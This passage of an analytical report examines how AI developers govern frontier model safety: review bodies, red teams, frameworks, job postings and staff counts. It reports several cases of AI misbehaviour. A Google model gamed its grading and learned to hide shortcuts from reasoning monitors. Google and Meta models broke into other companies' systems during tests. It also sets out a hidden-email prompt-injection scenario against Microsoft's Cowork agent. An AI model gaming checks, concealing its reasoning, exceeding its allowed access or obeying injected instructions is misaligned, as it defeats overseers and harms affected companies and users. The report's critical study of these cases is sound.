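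A separate part deals with loss of control. Google found that AI was automating some components of AI research, with people still involved, but found no significant end-to-end acceleration. The lower of the framework's two critical levels for AI research is reached when AI has sped up progress substantially beyond its historical rate. Google may use information about its own research to judge this, because it reasons that no outsider will try harder than Google to speed up AI research. Google probably has the best evidence, but outsiders can do little to check it, and Google would have to add safeguards if it found that progress had accelerated.

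In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on the day of the wider release, Dragan and Popa (2026) reported that Argon had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading. They also reported that in one training run, Google had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

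The model had learned to stop writing about its shortcuts, so anyone monitoring its reasoning would have seen an improvement that was partly false. Google's framework mentions monitoring this written reasoning as a possible extra safeguard for high-risk internal use. A governance function could therefore accept a model because of a safeguard that the training team had already weakened by accident. It would need someone who knew how the training had gone, as well as the final test results, to notice the problem. This supports OpenAI's case for keeping safety staff close to the people training the models, even if others outside that group judge the result.

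Under the arrangement Google described in February, the Launch Review forum had final approval over Argon. The Responsibility and Safety Council could review the ethics and safety assessments, and Legg's council could recommend measures. Google has not explained in its framework what happens when these bodies disagree, or whether DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, can overrule the forum.

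Outside testers provide some check on this process. For Gemini 3, the previous generation, Google obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among others, and gave the UK AI Security Institute early access. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a "double-blind" evaluation of a Gemini Flash Lite model with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. The arrangement gives the testers no say over a release, but it keeps their questions in a cryptographic "box" so that the questions cannot leak into the training of later models. Assurance evaluations address the same problem, but they protect the questions from one team rather than the whole company.

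### What the rest of Google does

Google DeepMind's forum approves models, but most people use Gemini through a product such as Search or Chrome. Google reviews those products separately, through centralised expert risk reviews and several dedicated forums. A model that passes DeepMind's review can therefore still need further safeguards before a product team may use it.

DeepMind could hardly settle some safeguards when it approves a model, because the risk depends on what the product allows the model to access. Chrome's agent, for example, can carry out tasks on websites. Google built a second model to check each action the agent proposes and veto those that don't match what the user wants. The agent must also ask the user before it makes a payment or posts on social media.

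Google's trust and safety department, led by vice president Laurie Richardson, handles much of the work on ordinary misuse and harmful content. Richardson and King (2026) presented the company's yearly account, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, for Google and DeepMind respectively. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, on subjects including child safety. The newer Novel AI Testing team evaluates advanced agents and systems that draw on a user's personal data.

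The content team is made up of different people from Google's AI Red Team, which the company introduced in 2023 as a companion to its existing security red team. The AI Red Team imitates hackers who attack AI systems, while the content team looks for harmful output.

DeepMind relies on Google's common security infrastructure, which staff check with penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). Its framework recommends security levels based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For models that reach a critical level of capability in weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which may include dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. It recommends Level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, for about the same cost as the team.

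Google has an advantage over young companies, which have to build much of this from nothing, but DeepMind doesn't control all the protection that its own risk judgements depend on. Google may accept a lower level of security than it recommends if other companies protect similar models no better, and it argues that the recommended levels will do little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

Google also designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and rents them to customers through its cloud business. The Frontier Safety Framework contains rules for models and the places where Google keeps their weights, but does not make any team responsible for the safety of the chips. The *Progress Report* mentions TPUs as an example of something AI has improved, since Google used its AlphaEvolve system to help design them. If a flaw in a TPU exposed one customer's data to another,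 Google's ordinary security engineers would presumably handle it. That would be the same kind of product security work that other chipmakers do, with no special connection to DeepMind's councils.

### The intrusions of September 2026

In September 2026 Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that the model had hacked three companies and that this was the first known breakout by one of Google's AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents in July. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026), nobody had detected Anthropic's intrusions when they happened. Google therefore had several weeks' notice that test environments could fail in this way without the developer detecting it.

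In confirming the intrusions, Google did not say who detected them. A developer can find such an incident in its own logs or learn of it from a company whose systems the model entered. Only the first would be evidence that Google's monitoring worked, and the time taken to detect the intrusions would still matter. The number of companies affected also doesn't show how much harm was done, since a model might read one file in one network and copy a customer database from another.

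It is equally hard to establish who was accountable for the tests. The framework requires the governance function to approve external releases and high-risk internal deployments, but a test of an unfinished model looks more like further development. Google promises to learn from incidents and to send material changes in a safety case back to the governance function, but these promises mainly concern models already in use. Several parts of the company would have had reason to handle the problem. DeepMind's evaluators know the test's purpose, central security knows how the model got out, and lawyers would have to deal with the companies affected.

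Someone assigning responsibility at Anthropic could at least start with the Responsible Scaling Officer, but Google's framework names no comparable person. The councils don't serve that purpose, because they advise on projects and are not in charge of the computers the projects run on. For an incident like this one, a single executive with the authority to stop all similar tests would be more useful than another review.

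## Microsoft, Meta and xAI: three further arrangements

Microsoft has a named officer for AI risk, which Google's framework lacks. The office of Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, writes the rules and reviews the most sensitive products, but other executives make the final decision on the company's most capable models. Meta keeps its safety testers inside the laboratory that builds its models. xAI had only a handful of safety staff in 2025, according to press reports, and Elon Musk has argued against a separate safety department.

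### Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI

Most people use Microsoft's AI inside a product such as Word or Outlook, often running on an OpenAI model, so much of the company's oversight concerns products. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* lists five functions for the Office of Responsible AI: setting internal policies, defining governance structures, helping teams adopt the practices, reviewing sensitive uses and helping to shape public policy. The public policy role fits awkwardly with the others, because an office that presents the company's approach to legislators has a reason to describe it favourably. However, the role also lets staff learn early what regulators are likely to ask for.

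The Responsible AI Council sits above the office and is led jointly by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), senior leaders hold quarterly oversight meetings with the council, and a board committee on environmental, social and public policy follows the programme. Below the council, each division has leaders who put policy changes into practice and "champions" who help product teams with daily questions.

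Crampton's reporting line is harder to establish. Hutson signed *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025) as head of the Trusted Technology Group, and Crampton signed it as chief responsible AI officer. That suggests the two work closely together, but not that one reports to the other. In the three lines model, the office would belong to the second line. Scott, who is also executive vice president of AI, would belong to the first, so the council combines people who build AI with people who oversee its risks.

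### Nearly 2,500 reviews in a year

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. That is too many for a council that meets quarterly, so an employee answers a few factual questions about each product, and software determines which requirements apply. This saves time on harmless features, but the employee often works for the team that wants to release the product, and a wrong answer could lead to a lighter review. Microsoft has added quality checks on the answers.

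The riskiest products go to the Office of Responsible AI as "Sensitive Uses". A product qualifies if its use or foreseeable misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Software that decides which patients get care first would qualify because it could affect their life opportunities. The office received more than 450 such cases over the same year, out of about 1,900 since 2019. Over 30% involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers.

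Microsoft describes this work as oversight and guidance, which leaves open whether the office can refuse a release that a product division wants. Its account of how it develops and releases AI includes many counts of reviews and training sessions but not the number of staff in the office, so readers cannot tell how much attention each of the 450 cases received.

Copilot Cowork, for example, is an agent that can send emails, schedule meetings and do other tasks in a company's Microsoft 365 account. It needed a Sensitive Use review because it acts on the user's behalf. The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team identified the main dangers, including harmful content, inaccurate work and hidden instructions. An attacker might hide an instruction in an email, and the agent might obey it as if it came from the user.

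The team developing Cowork then ran the evaluations itself. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to these problems, but gives no scores and doesn't say what it compared the results with. The developers limited Cowork to files and functions that the user could already access, and made it flag suspected attacks. Cowork must also ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request.

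That exception could let an attack through. Suppose a manager tells Cowork to answer all urgent emails, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to send the sender a list of clients. The approval step may not stop this reply because the manager has already agreed to replies, so Cowork would have to recognise the attack. Microsoft released the agent to early users in late March 2026 and more widely in June, which gave the team about three months to find such failures while fewer people were using it. Microsoft did not identify who approved either release.

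### The AI Red Team

According to Microsoft, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed its AI Red Team in 2018, initially with cybersecurity experts who looked for weaknesses an attacker could use. The team now also tests for other harms. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the team as independent of the product teams. It attacks the models and products that Microsoft considers high-risk, while developers usually attack the rest themselves and have the results checked before launch.

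The team completed more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. There were nearly 2,500 product reviews in a slightly later twelve-month period, or roughly 25 for every operation. The team's independence therefore protects users only if the right products reach it through the earlier sorting.

Microsoft also pays for work outside the company. In July 2026, its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on what they study. A second part of the programme recruits specialists to join the red team's own tests, such as people who know a language or type of attack that the staff do not. The laboratories can publish unwelcome results more freely than a contractor could, but the specialists are more likely to see a product before its release.

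Outsiders also find problems after release. Researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a record in customers' audit logs. A separate Microsoft system had recorded the activity, so the company could search more than 90 million security logs for signs that anyone had exploited the flaw. It found none, and fixed the flaw. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates such reports, received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and turned more than 600 into full AI safety or security cases.

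### Microsoft's own frontier models

For years, Microsoft's most important decisions about frontier models were about those made by OpenAI. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes dated from 2021. The board gave Microsoft, a large customer and investor, a formal role in judging OpenAI's models. In 2023, Microsoft said the companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model reaching one would need a review before its first release or its use in further products.

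Microsoft had little need of such a process for its own models because its agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI and limited the size of the models it could train, Fortune (2025) reported. That changed in November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, set up the MAI Superintelligence Team. Semafor reported that some of the division's leaders, including its chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, would join the new team. At first Suleyman led both the team and the wider division, which made consumer products such as Copilot. In March 2026 Microsoft put Jacob Andreou, who reports to the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in charge of Copilot, leaving Suleyman to concentrate on models.

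Suleyman told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he promised systems that would serve people and have limited autonomy. This is a research aim, and other parts of the company set the controls on releases.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, has the same title as OpenAI's later document but differs in scope. It applies to Microsoft's own frontier models, and to other companies' models if Microsoft retrains them with more than a third of the computing power used to make the original. It would therefore not cover a new OpenAI model that Microsoft sells unchanged, though Microsoft's general AI programme still would. The framework does not mention the Deployment Safety Board.

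Staff screen a model during its first phase of training, after that phase, after later training and again before deployment. They start with general tests of reasoning, software engineering and similar skills. If a model does well enough on these, they test it for specific dangers and rate each one low, medium, high or critical. For autonomy, the levels are fairly concrete:

| Level | What the model can do by itself |
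|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Work worth a few hours, with human help when complex errors occur |
| High | A range of tasks worth several days, or nearly all coding at expert level |
| Critical | All of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that reduce the risk to medium or lower. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot achieve that.

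Executives responsible for the AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the test results and a recommendation, with reasons for believing that the safeguards work and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. They must also judge whether the testing was an honest attempt to find out what the model can do. This check is useful because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe even if nobody falsifies the results.

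Executives responsible for governance make the decision, not the head of the model group as such. Experts independent of the developers also decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. But Microsoft does not name the executives or their possible delegates. Scott helps lead the governance programme and is also in charge of AI, so governance may not be fully separate from development. Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, reviews changes to the framework, but the framework gives her no separate vote on a model.

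Two of the five risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, have no thresholds yet. Microsoft added them in 2026 and is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. An executive who received a worrying result on either would have to interpret it without a predefined standard.

Microsoft released its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, to selected customers first, then in public preview in August 2026. Its developers focused on harmful content, misuse for cyberattacks and risks from agents. For the private preview, Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to a technical paper for the safety tests. Microsoft is both the model's provider and the card's publisher, but the card's entry for acceptable use policy reads "The provider has not supplied this information".

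The model group has also begun to build its own safety tools. After releasing the image generator MAI-Image-1 in autumn 2025, it built a testing platform, which it used alongside Microsoft's central tests on the next version, MAI-Image-2. Reviewers looked at more than 2,000 images from MAI-Image-2 and found very few that might be harmful, such as a crying child holding a toy. They had earlier tightened the filters for images of children, accepting that this would block some harmless pictures. People who work on the model are well placed to make such adjustments, and the central reviewers can then check the results.

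### Meta after its Responsible AI team

The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI, and that the staff would keep supporting that work across the company. OpenAI similarly broke up its Superalignment team six months later, though Meta's team had worked mainly on problems in existing systems, such as fairness.

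Fortune (2025) reported in June that Mark Zuckerberg had gathered the rest of Meta's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the company's first chief AI officer. Wang soon divided the labs into four teams, none of them a safety team. According to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*, which relays a Bloomberg report, one would develop models under Wang, another would do fundamental research, and the other two would handle products and infrastructure.

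Safety staff work below that level. The clearest evidence is Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, published on 9 July 2026, which lists the labs' "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the AI Security Team as its authors. The first team's name covers three jobs that other companies have often divided: measuring dangerous abilities, attacking the model, and making it behave as intended. Combining these jobs in one team can help staff use failed tests to improve training, but it also means that the people who judge how well the safety training worked are colleagues of those who did it.

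Those teams apply Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, which cover cybersecurity, chemical and biological harm, and loss of control. Meta published the framework in April 2026 to replace its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, and called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The same day, it announced its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which sets out the evidence behind the first model's launch and how the company reached the decision.

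For Muse Spark 1.1, the testers rated the model's capacity for loss of control as "moderate or lower". They concluded that safeguards had reduced the remaining risk in all three areas to the same level, and said Meta was therefore releasing the model. As at Microsoft, the rating after safeguards matters most, so a release can depend on how hard the testers tried to break those safeguards. The author list shows who did the testing, but these may not be the people with authority to release the model.

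Meta has also hired security specialists. In June 2026, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that three co-founders of Virtue AI were joining the labs with members of their team. Virtue AI made tools for automated red teaming and for controlling AI systems while they run. Bo Li and Dawn Song would report to Nat Friedman, who led the products team in 2025. Sanmi Koyejo would report to Rob Fergus, the head of fundamental research. Reporting to Friedman should put Li and Song close to decisions about what users get, but Friedman also has products to deliver.

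### Automated risk reviews at Meta

A separate process covers changes to Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other products. Reviewers used to examine new features for risks to privacy, young people and others before release. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with conditions to meet before launch. The team would confirm that it had met them.

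Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. NPR's documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts can be true if many changes in those areas are routine. It then matters who decides which changes are routine, because a feature that looks minor to its engineers may expose teenagers' locations to strangers.

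Microsoft's questionnaire also sorts products automatically, but it does so to assign requirements, whereas Meta's system reportedly makes many of the decisions. Human reviewers can still catch a sorting mistake later, but a mistaken approval may go unnoticed until users complain. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation because automation had taken over some of the work. The cuts would leave fewer people to notice such errors.

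These product reviews are separate from the tests of frontier models, so automating the review of a feature such as a new Instagram button does not mean that software approved Muse Spark.

### Meta's model enters another company's systems

In August 2026, CNN reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and Meta confirmed it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar intrusions. Meta's confirmation does not establish who noticed the intrusion, how long the model had access or how soon Meta told the other company.

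The incident is a good reason to check whether the tests behind the framework's loss-of-control ratings measure how a model behaves in a real environment. It does not disprove the July rating of Muse Spark 1.1, because a model can enter the wrong network through a badly configured test and still be far from escaping human control.

### xAI: risk owners and a very small team

xAI published a draft risk management framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final text in August. In the draft, the company said it intended to appoint "risk owners" for areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A risk owner is the person who answers for one danger, which is a sensible idea if everyone knows who that person is and what they can stop. xAI did not name any.

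An incident in May 2025 showed the need for such authority. Grok, xAI's chatbot, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without permission and bypassed the usual review. It promised to prevent employees from making such changes without review, publish the instructions and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI apologised and blamed a change to code that fed instructions to the chatbot, rather than the underlying model.

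Both incidents raised the question of who had to approve a change before it reached millions of people, although neither was the kind of catastrophe the framework mainly addresses. Monitoring can shorten such an incident, but a reviewer with the power to block the change might prevent it.

Reports in early 2026 suggested that xAI had few people to do this work. In January, after users had made Grok produce sexualised images of real people, CNN reported that three members of xAI's safety staff had left in the preceding weeks. The Washington Post reported that the safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. In February a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI.

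Some of these sources were anonymous, and former employees may have grievances, but their accounts agree on the main point, and Musk did not point to a larger team in reply. He wrote on X that safety was everyone's job, and dismissed the idea of a separate department that had no power and existed to reassure outsiders. His criticism of powerless departments is fair, but someone still has to decide what happens when the people building a feature want to release it and a colleague objects. X restricted the editing of images of real people in January, after governments had begun to act.

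SpaceX, which Musk also runs, took over xAI in February 2026. Musk then divided xAI's staff into four groups, for the Grok chatbot, coding, image and video generation, and Macrohard, a project to build agents that do office work. None was a safety group. SpaceX has long experience of engineering safety in rockets, but the merger left Musk at the top of xAI's reporting line.

It also made xAI's legal position clearer. With SpaceX's revenue counted, xAI is well above California's revenue threshold for large developers, so it would qualify as one if it trains a sufficiently large model. Its framework promises risk owners, which is a specific commitment the state can ask about.

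### Chinese developers

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined Microsoft, Meta, xAI and others in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, agreeing to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to meet them. DeepSeek signed a separate set of commitments with other Chinese firms in December 2024, but it is not known to have named an executive responsible for safety or said who can stop a release. The decision to release matters more for DeepSeek because it publishes the weights of its main models and cannot withdraw them later.

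## Job postings and headcounts at the model developers

Developers describe their safety jobs in more detail in job postings than in their frameworks, but a job can change soon after the company advertises it. OpenAI's search for a head of preparedness is the clearest example.

### Head of Preparedness, as advertised and eight months later

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a *Head of Preparedness* at $555,000 a year plus equity. It asked for deep expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field, but set no minimum years of experience. The job was in Safety Systems, and OpenAI did not name the manager it would report to. It described the staff as a "small, high-impact team".

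Altman described the job somewhat differently from the posting. In a post on X on 27 December, he said the new head would help reduce harms such as those to users' mental health and to cybersecurity, Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune. The posting gives cyber and biological risks as examples but does not mention mental health. It ties the job to the Preparedness Framework, which covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths.

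Under OpenAI's job posting, one person would run the whole programme. The head would own its strategy "end-to-end", lead the capability evaluations, oversee the design of safeguards and keep the framework up to date. The head would also develop threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how someone could use a model to cause harm. The head had to make sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions", but the posting did not include a right to block a launch.

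By August 2026 Dylan Scandinaro, who had been OpenAI's head of preparedness for about five months, was working only on the implications of AI that improves itself. TNW called this a narrower brief and, on most accounts, a harder one. The subject leaders who report to Saachi Jain can probably handle most of the evaluations and safeguards in the original job description, but someone also has to set common standards. The cyber leader might treat a 5% success rate on a dangerous task as alarming while the biology leader tolerates 20%, and a head of preparedness could have made them use the same rule. Setting that rule now falls to Jain, unless OpenAI has given the task to someone it hasn't named.

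Another vacancy, OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, covers part of the gap. The person hired would "own" the company's overall approach to identifying and forecasting severe risks, from misuse to loss of control. They would work with the "Bio and Cyber Leads" to estimate how much risk remains after safeguards, and explain to colleagues why some expensive precautions should come first. OpenAI mentioned no staff or budget for the threat modeller, who would have to persuade others to act on the priorities.

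Two OpenAI job postings also weakly support the company's denial that it disbanded its Preparedness team. *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, which was on OpenAI's careers site in August 2026, describes a Preparedness team in the present tense. So does *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, which advertises a job on the subject Scandinaro took up. The support is weak because companies often reuse an old team description long after the team has changed.

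### Posts that run the rules

Anthropic advertised one governance job twice in 2026, changing it considerably between the two postings. In January, it sought a "pragmatic generalist" as *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, to talk to the security, alignment and safeguards teams, analyse risks and look for the most promising ways to reduce them. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and either a deep understanding of catastrophic AI risks or the ability to acquire one quickly.

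By July, Anthropic asked for at least eight years' experience running compliance or governance programmes in which a missed step had real consequences outside the organisation. The manager would keep a record of every model and the obligations it triggers, manage Risk Reports from testing to publication, and take policy changes through board approval. The top of the pay range fell from $285,000 to $235,000.

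Anthropic had rewritten the policy around regular Risk Reports in February, so it probably needed someone to get them out on time. It may also have filled the generalist's job in the meantime, in which case the July post was an addition. The July manager has little power over a launch. Before each one, the manager collects the required reviews and reports any gaps "early enough to act on them". If the security review of a model is unfinished on the planned release day, the manager can bring in the people responsible for the policy, and they decide. Anthropic wanted someone who could "hold a line on process while staying pragmatic".

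OpenAI's programme manager for safety has similar duties. The manager tracks risks, safeguards and decision points from early planning until after launch, and runs the incident management programme. OpenAI also wanted the manager to "streamline" its safety reviews. That could mean removing duplicate paperwork, which would clearly be an improvement, or spending less time on each model, which might not be.

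Google DeepMind has advertised a more senior post, *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind*, to lead a research team working on the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). Applicants need a doctorate or equivalent experience, plus three years of research in frontier AI safety or governance. The scientist would write updates to the framework, estimate the risks a model would pose without safeguards, assess whether the safeguards have reduced those risks enough, and write Google's public safety reports.

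One team would therefore help to draft the rules, apply them and explain the result to the public. Its members would know what each rule was meant to achieve, but they would also be the least likely to notice that they had made it too lenient. The scientist would "represent" the risk assessment programme in the launch process, which again is not the same as having a vote.

The posting is broader than the framework in one respect. The scientist would judge whether safeguards are adequate for "further development" as well as deployment, while the framework requires safeguards on a model's behaviour only for external release and some internal uses. Google's staff may check more than the company has promised, or the advertisement may be loosely worded.

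A second governance job at Google DeepMind, *Governance Manager, Frontier AI Safety and Policy, DeepMind*, deals mainly with outsiders. It requires seven years in public policy, national security or the AI industry, and three years focused on frontier AI safety. The manager would set up procedures for governments to test models, including classified tests, and negotiate how companies disclose incidents across borders. The manager would also shape the company's position on who should be allowed to audit advanced AI and what access auditors should get. Someone who knows how the models work can help make such rules practical, but a developer also has an interest in undemanding auditors.

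### Technical posts

Anthropic puts engineering skill ahead of a background in safety when hiring for alignment research. Its posting for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and asks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, but only "some familiarity" with technical safety research. A typical project is to train a model to defeat the company's safety techniques and measure how often it succeeds.

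Anthropic's alignment team also assesses models before release, develops defences against attacks on them, and studies whether models might have interests that matter morally. Anthropic therefore has people working on safeguards in both this team and its Safeguards team.

Anthropic's Safeguards team advertised on 10 July 2026 for an engineer to attack the company's products as a criminal would, by combining several weaknesses (*Red Team Engineer, Safeguards*, 2026). For example, the engineer might open a hundred accounts with stolen card details and spread a forbidden request across them, so that no single account looks suspicious. Applicants need experience in penetration testing or similar work, and a public record such as published vulnerabilities.

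Anthropic uses the term "red team" for more than one kind of job. Its 2025 posting *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* is for an engineer to build automated tests of whether new models are safe to release. Counting Anthropic's red teamers by job title would combine people who work on payment fraud with people who work on biological weapons.

Google DeepMind's job posting *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026) requires five years of work with deep learning or large models. The engineer would study how models might cause harm through routes including loss of control, automated AI research, cyberattacks and manipulation, and choose tests that give the most useful information for the time and computing power available. For example, rerunning a test that a model is almost certain to pass would be less useful than running one whose result could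 change which safeguards the model needs.

In another version of the advertisement, Google DeepMind placed the Risk Assessment team within Frontier Safety, itself part of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Rohin Shah and colleagues described the same structure in 2024.

Microsoft has put at least one security job, *Principal Product Manager, AI Model Security*, inside the group that builds its models. Microsoft likens this group, Microsoft AI's Superintelligence Team, to a startup. A security manager there can learn about a new model early, but works for people who want to finish it.

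Microsoft AI's *Member of Futures Team (Frontier Risk & Alignment)* is a research post on the dangers of advanced AI. In March 2026, a job site copied its text under the wrong title, as Microsoft AI's *Technical Program Manager* (2026), so anyone collecting postings from such sites could have counted one job as two. According to the copied text, the researcher reports to Frontier Risk & Alignment, a sub-team of the Futures team.

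Job postings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave some salary information and named teams or departments, but did not name individual managers.

| Field | Company | Post | Annual pay, before equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | OpenAI | Head of Preparedness | $555,000 |
| Alignment | Anthropic | Alignment engineer or scientist | $350,000–500,000 |
| Evaluation | OpenAI | Threat modeller | $325,000 |
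| Evaluation | Google DeepMind | Risk assessment engineer | $174,000–253,000, plus 15% target bonus |
| Safeguards | Anthropic | Red team engineer | $320,000–405,000 |
| Security | Microsoft AI | Product manager, model security | $139,900–274,800 |
| Governance | Google DeepMind | Risk modelling lead | $207,000–300,000, plus 20% target bonus |
| Governance | Anthropic | Programme manager, scaling policy (July) | $190,000–235,000 |
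| Governance | OpenAI | Programme manager, safety | $162,000–240,000 |

These figures exclude shares, which can be worth a great deal at a fast-growing company, so they are a poor basis for ranking employers. Location also affects the comparison. Microsoft AI says the Futures team post pays £74,700 to £122,600 in London.

Salary comparisons within a company are safer. The midpoint of Anthropic's range for alignment research is $425,000, exactly twice the midpoint for the manager who runs its scaling policy. Competition for people who can train large models explains much of the difference. The difference also means that the manager may have to chase much better-paid colleagues when a Risk Report is late.

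### How many people work on safety

Developers rarely publish the number of people who work on safety, and the figures they do publish depend heavily on definitions. In May 2023, Natasha Crampton wrote that Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, only 129 of them full-time and the rest as a core part of another job. In September 2021, Facebook, now Meta, said that 40,000 people worked on safety and security. That total included thousands who reviewed posts on its social networks, so it gives almost no indication of how many people tested AI models.

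Google DeepMind has published growth rates instead of headcounts. In their 2024 post, Shah and colleagues wrote that the AGI Safety and Alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. The team had therefore nearly doubled, but its size can't be calculated from these percentages, which would fit growth from 10 people to 19 or from 50 to 95.

The best counts for OpenAI and xAI still come from former employees and the press. They reported that about 16 people were working on AGI safety at OpenAI in August 2024, and that xAI had two or three safety staff for most of 2025. Each count covers one group at one time, and neither includes everyone who filtered outputs or protected the company's network.

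*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. McAleese's figure for 2022 was about 400 in total. The analysis lists organisations and estimates the staff at each, which is reasonable for small organisations that name their staff on a website but much less certain for large companies, where outsiders have to guess.

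Microsoft's 350 responsible AI people in 2023 were close to McAleese's total for the world a year earlier. The two figures are compatible because Microsoft's includes people working on fairness and privacy in ordinary products, while McAleese focused mainly on people trying to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts judged eight developers on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The grades cover far more than staffing, including whether a company tests its models and publishes the results, so the index can't replace a headcount. A company could double its safety staff and keep the same grade if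 it published nothing new.

### What counts as safety staff

Calder, the invented developer, illustrates how much the definition matters. Suppose it has 800 employees, including its eight evaluators, 12 alignment researchers, 60 people in safeguards and 40 in information security.

| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and evaluation | 20 | 2.5% |
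| The same, plus safeguards | 80 | 10% |
| The same, plus information security | 120 | 15% |

Calder could publish any of these percentages without lying. It could also calculate the share of research staff alone. If 200 employees work in research, including the 20 evaluators and alignment researchers, that share is 10%. A journalist who reads that "10% of Calder works on safety" can't tell whether that means 20 people or 80.

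The narrow definition suits questions about long-term research, because a network engineer will not work out how to align a more capable model. It is too narrow for questions about whether a criminal could steal the weights. None of the three definitions includes Calder's risk officer and auditors, although they do some of the most important checking.

Reorganisations can also change the count. Since July 2026, OpenAI's safety staff have reported to a vice president of research and safety. If a researcher there spends half their time improving a model's programming and half training it to report its mistakes, OpenAI could count that person as one safety employee, half of one or none. The reorganisation might increase the amount of safety work while making the safety staff look smaller, or reduce the work while making the staff look larger.

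### When AI agents do the research

Headcounts also leave out work done by AI. Anthropic's alignment posting lists automated alignment research, meaning AI systems that speed up and improve the research, as one of the team's subjects. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported results from such work at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

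The result suggests that agents can replace some human labour in alignment, at least on failures that people have identified and can measure. An agent can work on such a failure all night, changing the training and checking the score. It is harder to notice a failure that nobody has described, or to realise that a model has learned to do well on the test without improving elsewhere. The result may also not carry over to the largest models, which could hide failures better.

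Two companies with 20 alignment researchers each may do very different amounts of work. One might give every researcher enough computing power to run 50 agents, while the other makes them apply for it each quarter, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team. Computing power matters even more now that researchers can use it to run agents that do research, as well as to run experiments.

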